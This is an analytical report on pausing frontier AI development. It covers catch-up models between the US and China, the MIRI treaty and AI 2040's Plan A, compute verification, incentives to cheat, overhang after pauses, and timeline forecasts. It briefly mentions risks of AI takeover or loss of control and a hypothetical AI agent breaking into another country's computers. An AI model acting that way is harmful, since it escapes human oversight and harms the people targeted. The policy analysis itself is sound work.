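
Rules for American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue, just as a pause by one company leaves its competitors free to. How long such a limit delays the frontier depends on how far behind the others are and how fast they can catch up. An agreement that binds both countries could delay it much longer, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

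### When one company pauses

The most advanced developer sets the frontier. If it pauses, the frontier stands still until it resumes or the runner-up catches up, so the delay equals the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter. A company that is three months ahead and stops for six weeks delays the frontier by six weeks. If it is two weeks ahead, it delays the frontier by two weeks, although its own models are six weeks late. A pause by a company in second place doesn't delay the frontier.

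The pauses of 2026 therefore probably delayed the frontier less than they delayed OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies held back some training in the summer, but Meta kept going. When Anthropic delayed its pretraining in November, its models and OpenAI's shared the lead on the capabilities index, so OpenAI could prevent most of the delay to the frontier by continuing its own work. The frontier would be delayed by the full six weeks only if Anthropic's unreleased models were at least six weeks ahead of its rivals' models.

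A rival's product launch during a pause doesn't prove that the rival has caught up, because the new product may be weaker than what the paused company already has. Rivals that copy the leader may also slow down, because they have less to copy. This slowdown is especially important when the rivals are in different countries.

### How long China would need to catch up

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. The second figure is larger because Chinese developers get much of their progress by distilling American models and using American methods, and after a stop they would gradually run out of things to copy.

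Gan turns this idea into an equation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). It uses the same capability scale as his work on risk caps, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that outperforms top experts. F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's:

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a, grows at rate γ as the follower adds chips, and gets a boost, φ, from AI that does research. The second term is copying, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month and stops if the follower takes the lead.

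Gan chose the numbers so that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. With those numbers, copying closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

The effect is easiest to see if the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. The catch-up time is then ln(1 + u)/δ, where u is the ratio of the follower's copying to its own research when the leader halts. If the lead is six months and catching up takes a year, u is about 3.9. The follower makes up about 4.1 months of the lead in the first six months and the remaining 1.9 months in the next six.

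The one-year figure is an input to the model, taken from the AI Futures Project's judgment, so the model can't confirm it. In the model, the figure holds only if the follower's own research is as slow as the leader's would be with 1.7% of its compute. The table shows how the catch-up time shrinks if the follower has more compute and relies less on copying. Every row assumes a six-month lag, and the compute shares follow from Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

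| Follower's compute for its own research, as a share of the leader's | Progress that comes from copying | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12 months |
| about 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| about 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 50% | none | 6.0 months |
| 100% | none | 4.4 months |

If Chinese developers have a tenth as much compute as American developers, a year is probably too long, and eight or nine months would be a better estimate. Smuggled and rented chips make China's true share hard to know.

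The leader can lengthen the catch-up time by making copying harder. In the model, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to a catch-up time of 12 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3. Gan uses the first change to represent better security and the second to represent limits on hardware. The larger effect of slowing copying depends on the assumption that China mostly copies. With a catch-up time of nine months, a small percentage cut in the follower's own research would add about twice as much time as the same percentage cut in copying.

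Security also affects whether the United States would lose its lead by pausing. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out government-backed thieves. If that is right, China could steal each new model soon after it is finished, and a country that slowed down while it improved security might end up with a larger lead than if it had raced ahead.

### How a domestic rule can raise global risk

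Gan also tests what happens when the leader adopts a domestic rule and the follower keeps racing. If only the risk from the leader's AI is counted, a cap on monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a lag on the models used in research lowers it to 68%. When the risk from the follower's AI is counted too, a domestic rule can raise the chance of a catastrophe.

| What the leader does | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both countries must finish |
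|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Caps monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models in research | 87% | 97% |
| Fixes shares: 5% capability research, 25% safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |

The risk cap and the lag slow progress mostly late in the takeoff period, when the AI Futures Project most wants extra time. But a late slowdown also lets a follower that keeps racing catch up at high capability, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. Fixed shares spread the delay more evenly, so the two countries spend less time at similar, dangerous levels of capability.

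The increase in risk appears only in the middle column, which assumes that the first country to reach AI that outperforms top experts also neutralises the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps through a defensive intervention. A slower leader therefore leaves the world exposed for longer. The last column assumes that each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes its own takeoff. In that case the risk cap makes no visible difference, the lag helps slightly, and a one-year pause loses most of its value. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so the increase in risk is a reason to test domestic rules against a foreign rival, but not to reject them.

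A leader that slows down too much can also lose its lead. In the model, the leader must keep using at least about 0.86% of its compute for capability research to stay ahead indefinitely. If it uses only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

### What a joint pause adds

In this model, a one-year pause by the leader alone lowers global risk almost as much as a joint pause, to 29% rather than 27%. But the leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for more than about a year, while a joint pause can last as long as both countries comply. A two-year joint pause lowers the risk to about 7%, and a three-year joint pause lowers it to 2.3%.

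Those figures again apply only if the first country to finish ends the danger. If both must finish to end it, a two-year joint pause still leaves a risk of 79%, mainly because the follower's safety work remains weak. An agreement may therefore need to cover both the pause and how the follower develops AI afterward.

### The MIRI treaty

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the strictest designs. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI but let people keep using today's systems. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

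The treaty sets limits, in FLOP, on the size of training runs. To enforce these limits, the countries would track AI chips and check how they are used. The treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the rules harder to verify.

The research ban makes up for the main weakness of a compute cap, which is that better methods get more capability out of a training run of the same size. But research is much harder to police than large training runs, which need very large data centres that inspectors can find. About half of the innovations studied by Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, needed no more than eight H100 chips, and inspectors can't watch every office that has eight chips.

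### What inspectors could check

Compute suits an arms-control agreement because inspectors can measure it and few companies have much of it. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors could check how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how the developer splits it between training and running models.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, two countries would each install simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in their own data centres. They would also build a shared data centre, checked by both, that could run computations on sensitive records without revealing either country's secrets. Other AI activities are likely to be harder to verify, according to the report.

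Preparation would make a sudden pause much less disruptive. The AI Futures Project suggests equipment that restricts existing chips to running finished models, so that customers keep their services while training stops. Without something like this, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped training.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed design is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, and Plan A delays it to 2040.

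| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | Both countries develop AI in audited data centres, under a shared ceiling that rises over time |
| 2035 | Development stops at the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2040 | The expert-level AI helps with safety research |
| 2040 | Development restarts, and superintelligence follows |

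In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world stops training new models while negotiators settle the rules, before the middle stage begins.

The plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* assumes that each country will cheat if it can. The two governments would first take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take another one to two years to develop.

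Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks the cost of verification is manageable. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that verification would then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Companies would also have to publish their research methods, though not their models' weights. Publication makes dangerous work easier to spot, but it also helps secret projects. Plan A therefore aims to slow the improvement of methods and get most of its progress from additional chips, because a secret project could use published methods but would still need its own chips. In one version of the scenario, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate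 that the project would take more than a decade to produce a runaway acceleration with those chips.

The additional chips would become a danger if the agreement collapsed. In the scenario, "mutually assured compute destruction" is meant to reduce this risk. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. Each country would supposedly destroy its chips before letting the other have them.

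The opposite approach is to restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this alone could delay capabilities by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That is plausible if better methods depend on compute, as they do in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If methods keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, the delay would be much shorter.

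### Why an agreement may weaken with time

During a joint pause, both countries stop advancing their models but keep accumulating chips, so the longer a country waits before secretly restarting, the faster it will close the same gap. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. The leader has that long to detect the cheating and respond.

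Gan then asks how much monitoring would keep both countries honest. Each country values a joint pause at 2.5, an open race at 1 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors detect an ongoing violation at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they catch it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught ends up in the open race, so cheating doesn't pay if:

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)] / w ≈ 0.383/w

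Monitoring costs each country 27 times m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race, so m can't exceed about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the response time is at least 6.9 months, and growing compute shortens it below that after month 18.9.

This is a weak kind of deterrence. Even when there is just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a cheater has a 68% chance of success. Lowering that to 50% would cost more than either country would pay, even at the start of the pause. A government that feared for its security might well want the chance of successful cheating to be lower.

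The date also moves a great deal when one assumption changes:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
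| The leader's secret advances also get faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has about 7% of the leader's compute, not 1.7% | 8.0 |

The figure of 31.8 months requires only cheaper monitoring, not shared safety research. Cooperation does not break down at that point, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and a country that cheated later would not have time to catch up before the other restarted on schedule.

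The 25.5-month figure is rougher. In Gan's simulation, equal safety research cuts the risk of a three-year joint pause by 32%. He applies this cut to the 10% risk he assumed for cooperation in the game, and leaves out the cost of checking the safety research.

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values he gives to cooperation, racing and cheating. When he instead uses the much higher risks from his own takeoff scenario, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so a cheater has no response to fear.

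The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that outperforms top experts. The follower would gain much less from cheating if only the final result mattered.

Plan A's inspections could slow a cheating country considerably. In Gan's scenario, the cheater secretly runs its whole research programme at full speed, but under Plan A it would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. By Gan's square-root rule, a country using 1.5% of its chips would do research about 12% as fast as it would with all of them. The country could also seize its audited data centres and use all its chips, but the other side would notice at once.

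A limit on chip production could keep the response time from shrinking at all, since it shrinks only because compute grows. Under Plan A, however, data centre construction continues, so the five-year pause depends heavily on whether inspections work and whether the promise to destroy chips is credible.

### Objections to an agreement

Arms-control treaties often end early. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted about three decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. Plan A therefore aims to make quick use of the time an agreement provides. It favors continued, careful development over a complete halt, partly because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so. It concedes that a complete halt would be better if the agreement were stable and more capable AI did little to help with safety.

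Another objection is that someone may discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make control of data centres useless. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as they do with some military technology, and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and vice versa. Another commenter replies that both governments would then know about any such method and could secretly use it. An agreement would hold only if each government feared the technology enough not to use it.

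Inspections can threaten a country's security. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is one reason arms control is rare, and Gan notes that his monitoring cost does not include this risk. Publishing all research would also end the United States' lead in methods. The AI Futures Project replies that losing the lead would matter less if Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway.

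China has a reason to accept an agreement, because an enforced tie is better than losing. The United States has a less obvious reason to give up its lead. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo answers that advanced AI threatens the country that builds it far more than nuclear weapons threaten their owner, because the country could lose control of the AI or someone could use it to seize power at home. This argument will persuade only people who already think those dangers are serious. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Plan A also expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose the most power.

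Plan A's designers give it, or something similar, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Where US–China talks stand

The official talks are much less ambitious than any of these designs. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

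In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the dialogue had begun. He expected the countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the talks were to continue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi for the third time that year. Neither the September agreement nor the plans Bessent described include a limit on compute or training.

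Trump has shown little interest in an international agreement. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, talked about keeping AI under human control. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be about as much as the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, as quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

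Even the incident channel needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. A likely case would be an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country. The United States took a first step in October, when Trump's AI task force told developers to report incidents. The channel could give the two governments practice in sharing sensitive information about AI, which any inspection scheme would also require.

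## What happens when a pause ends

These limits can end if a company finishes its security work, a court strikes down a law, or a treaty collapses. The earlier example of a six-month stop assumed that progress would resume at its old rate. According to the overhang argument, it would resume faster, because developers that gained chips, data or methods during the limit could use them all as soon as it ended and win back part of the lost time.

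The catch-up itself could also be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains that safety researchers would have less time with each new model, and society less time to adapt to it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, counts overhangs among the ways restraint could do net harm. He still thinks that even a temporary slowdown can make a significant positive difference.

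### What builds up under different limits

If a limit stops companies from making chips, developers have roughly as much compute when it ends as when it began, and few stored chips to help them catch up. If a limit only bans new data centres and chip factories keep running, chips can pile up in warehouses, as Nvidia's have in Hong Kong.

The AI Futures Project's proposed pause for American companies would allow a much larger build-up of chips, because customer revenue would help pay for them. On the day the pause ended, developers could move many of those chips to research. More efficient ways to run existing models would free up still more compute.

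Chips that must sit idle earn nothing, so developers have less money and less reason to buy more. But the chips they already own remain ready for use. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could fuel a very fast takeoff if an international agreement broke down.

New methods can accumulate under any of these limits unless the rules also restrict research. Many innovations need only a few chips to develop, so researchers could work on them during a ban on large training runs and apply them at full scale afterwards.

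### A twelve-month pause, step by step

Gan's model of the takeoff period shows how much of a delay might remain after a pause ends. As before, the model assumes that compute doubles every six months, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, and takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Suppose a developer stops all capability research for the first 12 months and then gives it the usual 50% of compute.

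Because of the square root, growing compute doubles research speed every 12 months. By month t, the research done at full speed is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. The whole takeoff therefore requires this much research:

2^(18/12) − 1 ≈ 1.83

AI also speeds up research as it improves, but this boost depends only on capability. The developer has to cover the same range of capability with or without the pause, so it needs the same 1.83 units. After the pause, it does that work between month 12 and the final month, T:

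2^(T/12) − 2^(12/12) = 1.83

T = 12 × log₂(3.83) ≈ 23.2

The final milestone arrives at month 23.2 instead of month 18, so a 12-month pause delays it by only 5.2 months. The takeoff shortens from 18 months to 11.2 months. A second calculation confirms this. Compute quadruples during the pause, so research restarts at twice its original speed, and 2 × (2^(11.2/12) − 1) also comes to about 1.83.

Earlier milestones are delayed more than later ones. The first advance after the restart comes 12 months late, and the halfway point about six months late. The upper half of the capability range, where Gan places three quarters of the danger, takes 2.1 months to cross instead of 2.9.

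The same method gives the results for other pauses at the start of takeoff:

| Length of pause | Takeoff after the pause | Delay to the final milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A longer pause leaves more of its delay in place, but it also makes the takeoff that follows much more abrupt. The later a milestone comes, the more of the lost time is made up before it is reached. If takeoff normally lasted 36 months, a 12-month pause at the start would delay its end by only two months.

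All of this assumes that developers learn nothing useful about capabilities during the pause. If they worked out ideas worth a quarter of a normal year's research, the 5.2-month delay would fall to about 4.1 months.

The model by Whitfill and colleagues gives a similar result for the period before takeoff. Suppose a year-long pause stops all training and experiments while compute grows fourfold, and methods would otherwise have become 3.5 times as efficient. The developer can use the extra compute for training as soon as the pause ends, but its methods are a year out of date, which leaves it about 5.7 months behind where it would have been without the pause.

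That gap then shrinks, because experiments run with much more compute soon outweigh the ones the developer missed. The size of the remaining gap depends on β, which measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. A year after the restart, the developer is one month behind if β is 1 and 2.6 months behind if β is 0.5. The calculation leaves out the time to complete a new training run, so the real catch-up would be somewhat slower.

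### How a gradual restart keeps the delay

A regulator can preserve the delay by limiting research after the pause. Compute has quadrupled by month 12, so a research share of 12.5% is enough to follow the original path exactly one year late, as in Gan's policy of starting with a year of safety research. Takeoff then lasts 18 months again.

The limit has this effect only if it stays in place throughout takeoff. If the regulator lifts it six months after the restart, the final delay falls to seven months. The table compares this with other ways of handling the same 12-month pause.

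| What happens to compute | Delay to the final milestone |
|---|---|
| It keeps growing, and research gets 50% after the pause | 5.2 months |
| It keeps growing, and research gets 12.5% for six months, then 50% | 7.0 months |
| It keeps growing, and research gets 25% after the pause | 8.4 months |
| It grows half as fast during the pause, and research then gets 50% | 8.4 months |
| It keeps growing, and research gets 12.5% after the pause | 12 months |
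| It stops growing during the pause, and research then gets 50% | 12 months |

Chips don't have to sit idle during a gradual restart, because developers can use compute above the limit to serve customers or do safety research. But a developer would see how much faster it could advance capabilities with those chips, and its incentive to break or overturn the limit would be strongest just after the pause.

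### Whether a fast restart is more dangerous

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if safety research achieves nothing. The developer waits while its AI is still fairly weak, which adds little danger, and then spends less time operating the more dangerous models that follow. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises the risk, because by then the model the developer keeps running is too dangerous.

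This result assumes that moving to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about overhang would dispute that, since a hurried developer has less time to notice problems. Gan acknowledges that a fast restart could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

The reduction is much larger when safety research works. At the productivity Gan assumes, a year-long pause that moves capability researchers' compute to safety cuts the risk to 15% if development then resumes along its original path. The risk is 20% in a similar pause that starts six weeks later and ends with a return to full speed.

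However, safety knowledge may lose its value as models advance through takeoff. If half of it does, the risk remaining after the pause and gradual restart is about 31% instead of 15%.

### What happened to other interrupted technologies

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The graphs came from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of sudden advances. A clear overhang would show steady growth, a pause caused by an outside event such as war or regulation, and then a rapid return to the old trend because the technology's main input had kept improving.

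The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War began, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and when a jet-powered car first broke the record, two years of very rapid gains followed. Even then the record didn't quite reach its old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

Optical cables and particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by rapid growth, but because engineers had reached the limits of one design and had to develop another. A later comment on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* adds the US Navy between the world wars as a possible partial case. The navies of the other great powers showed no such pattern, and a navy's size depends more on politics than on technology.

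The end of Prohibition in the United States is a different kind of test, because the government lifted the ban completely. Americans drank less alcohol after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that years of improvements in other industries had suddenly made alcohol much cheaper. But AI Impacts couldn't find comparable figures for production costs.

AI Impacts concludes that progress after an AI pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than quickly catch up to the old trend. The evidence is fairly weak. Few of the graphs it examined show a long interruption with an outside cause, so there were few chances to observe a catch-up. None of the examples had an input that grew as fast as AI compute or that companies could move to the paused activity within days. The examples are a good reason not to assume a full catch-up, but they are little help in estimating how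 large a partial one would be.

### Why the catch-up might be smaller

Chip production may slow during a pause. AI Impacts expects an AI pause to slow progress in chips too, because AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips. Carmakers' record attempts, by contrast, were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engine makers could ignore an interruption. If compute grew only half as fast during Gan's 12-month pause, the final delay would be 8.4 months instead of 5.2. The case for a chip slowdown is weaker if developers can keep serving customers, since they would still have a reason to buy chips.

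Extra chips also can't speed up some kinds of research. They let a developer run more experiments at once, but an experiment that depends on another's result still has to wait for it, and some problems appear only after people have used a model for months. If takeoff required a sequence of such steps lasting at least 15 months, it could not shrink to 11.2 months, and a 12-month pause would delay its end by at least nine months. Nobody has measured how long this sequence is, and AI that chooses better experiments might shorten it.

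Governments seldom remove restrictions completely, either. In 1974 scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. On a smaller scale, OpenAI kept its expensive new monitoring when it resumed training after its pauses in 2026. Texas's environmental agency, by contrast, went back to normal permit reviews.

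AI Impacts also expects a ban to drive away investors and researchers, and the researchers to return more slowly. This is plausible if the ban lasts years. The pauses of 2026 were too short to test it, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. He assumes that they have about 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

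(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. A delay can do better than either choice if safety research makes the launch less risky, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is a few years at most. The best delay is short when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

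Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. When developers can test how safe a system is, he favours launching early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it fails.

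He also warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. According to Gan, he lists compute overhang as one of the dangers. Another is that systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons, destabilise politics or start a war. A long pause would prolong exposure to these threats without the protection that a safe superintelligence might provide.

In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic says that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and has almost no relevance to policy. Someone replied in its defense that it is one part of a wider moral view. The calculation counts only people alive today, which matters a great deal because anyone who also counts future generations sees extinction as a much greater loss and would usually accept a longer delay.

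Gan's equations give a reason to pause late that doesn't depend on Bostrom's ethics. A later pause causes a longer delay because less of takeoff remains in which to catch up. A 12-month pause delays the final milestone by 5.2 months if it begins at the start, 8.1 months if it begins at month 9, and 10.6 months if it begins at month 15. But a later pause is riskier because the developer already has a dangerous model, and the best moment to pause may be hard to recognise. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to wait for the Automated Coder might change its mind, or might agree that the milestone had arrived only after developers had passed more dangerous ones.

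## Forecasts with and without a slowdown

Whether governments have time to act before the Automated Coder arrives depends on when it would arrive without their intervention. The best-known forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Others predict when a milestone will actually arrive, allowing for anything governments and companies might do. The two sets of dates differ mostly for other reasons, so the gap between them is a poor estimate of how much a slowdown would delay AI.

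### What each forecast assumes

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has based its forecast dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for delays such as regulation, but some of its forecasters assumed no such delays. The new dates therefore aren't strictly comparable with the older ones.

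Its simplest method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. In August Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when the Automated Coder arrived. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. That is close to the mid-2028 median Kokotajlo gave in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), down from late 2029 three months before. A limit on compute would lengthen the doubling time and push the date back.

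The group's dates moved much further in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". At this milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Their methods for dating the Superhuman AI Researcher give somewhat different answers:

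| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

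Several other published forecasts use the same condition. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence without any slowdown. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%.

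These are among the shortest published timelines. Even most people who fear an AI takeover think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. The next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that beats experts in every field, may depend on data that developers can collect only slowly. He also thinks more compute for experiments probably caused part of Anthropic's acceleration. If he is right, a limit on compute would slow progress more than the AI Futures Project's reading of the evidence implies.

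Naam argues that the forecasts already exceed what companies see in practice. The length of real tasks that AI could handle with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 had projected.

The Forecasting Research Institute and the forecasting site Metaculus ask forecasters what will actually happen, so the forecasts reflect how likely forecasters think laws, pauses and wars are. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. Metaculus collects predictions continuously, and the values below are from late July.

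| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that outperforms top experts | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | No slowdown interventions | Median perhaps early 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
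| Metaculus | First general AI system | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |

### Why the medians can't be subtracted

The 2027 and 2050 dates refer to different achievements, so the 23 years between them do not measure how long regulation and other obstacles would delay AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to do AI research. The institute's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus's general AI system also needs enough skill with robotics to assemble a complicated model car.

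The choice of definition alone can shift an AGI forecast by decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

The institute's median dates are also conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Including the remaining 20% of cases would make the medians later.

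Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Part of the gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2050 may therefore be forecasting error.

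A forecaster's dates can also change by years for reasons unrelated to regulation. Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after the METR assessment. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project had pushed back its dates for full coding automation by three to five years, mainly because it improved its model.

Even if one forecaster gave both dates for the same milestone, the difference would not be the delay that a limit causes. Suppose a forecaster thinks that superintelligence would be equally likely to arrive in any month until it did, with a median wait of three years. The forecaster also sees a 20% chance that governments immediately adopt something like Plan A and delay superintelligence by ten years. The overall median is then the time t, in years, at which:

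0.8 × (1 − 2^(−t/3)) = 0.5

The median wait is about 4.2 years when the forecast includes a 20% chance of an agreement, only 15 months longer than the median without one. The average wait rises more, by two years, because the agreement would cause a ten-year delay if it happened. With a 5% chance of agreement, the medians differ by about three months.

A survey could ask for separate dates with and without a pause, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that conditional forecasts don't measure cause and effect. Governments are more likely to impose a pause if AI is advancing quickly, so forecasters might give an *earlier* date for worlds with a pause, even if they think every pause causes a delay.

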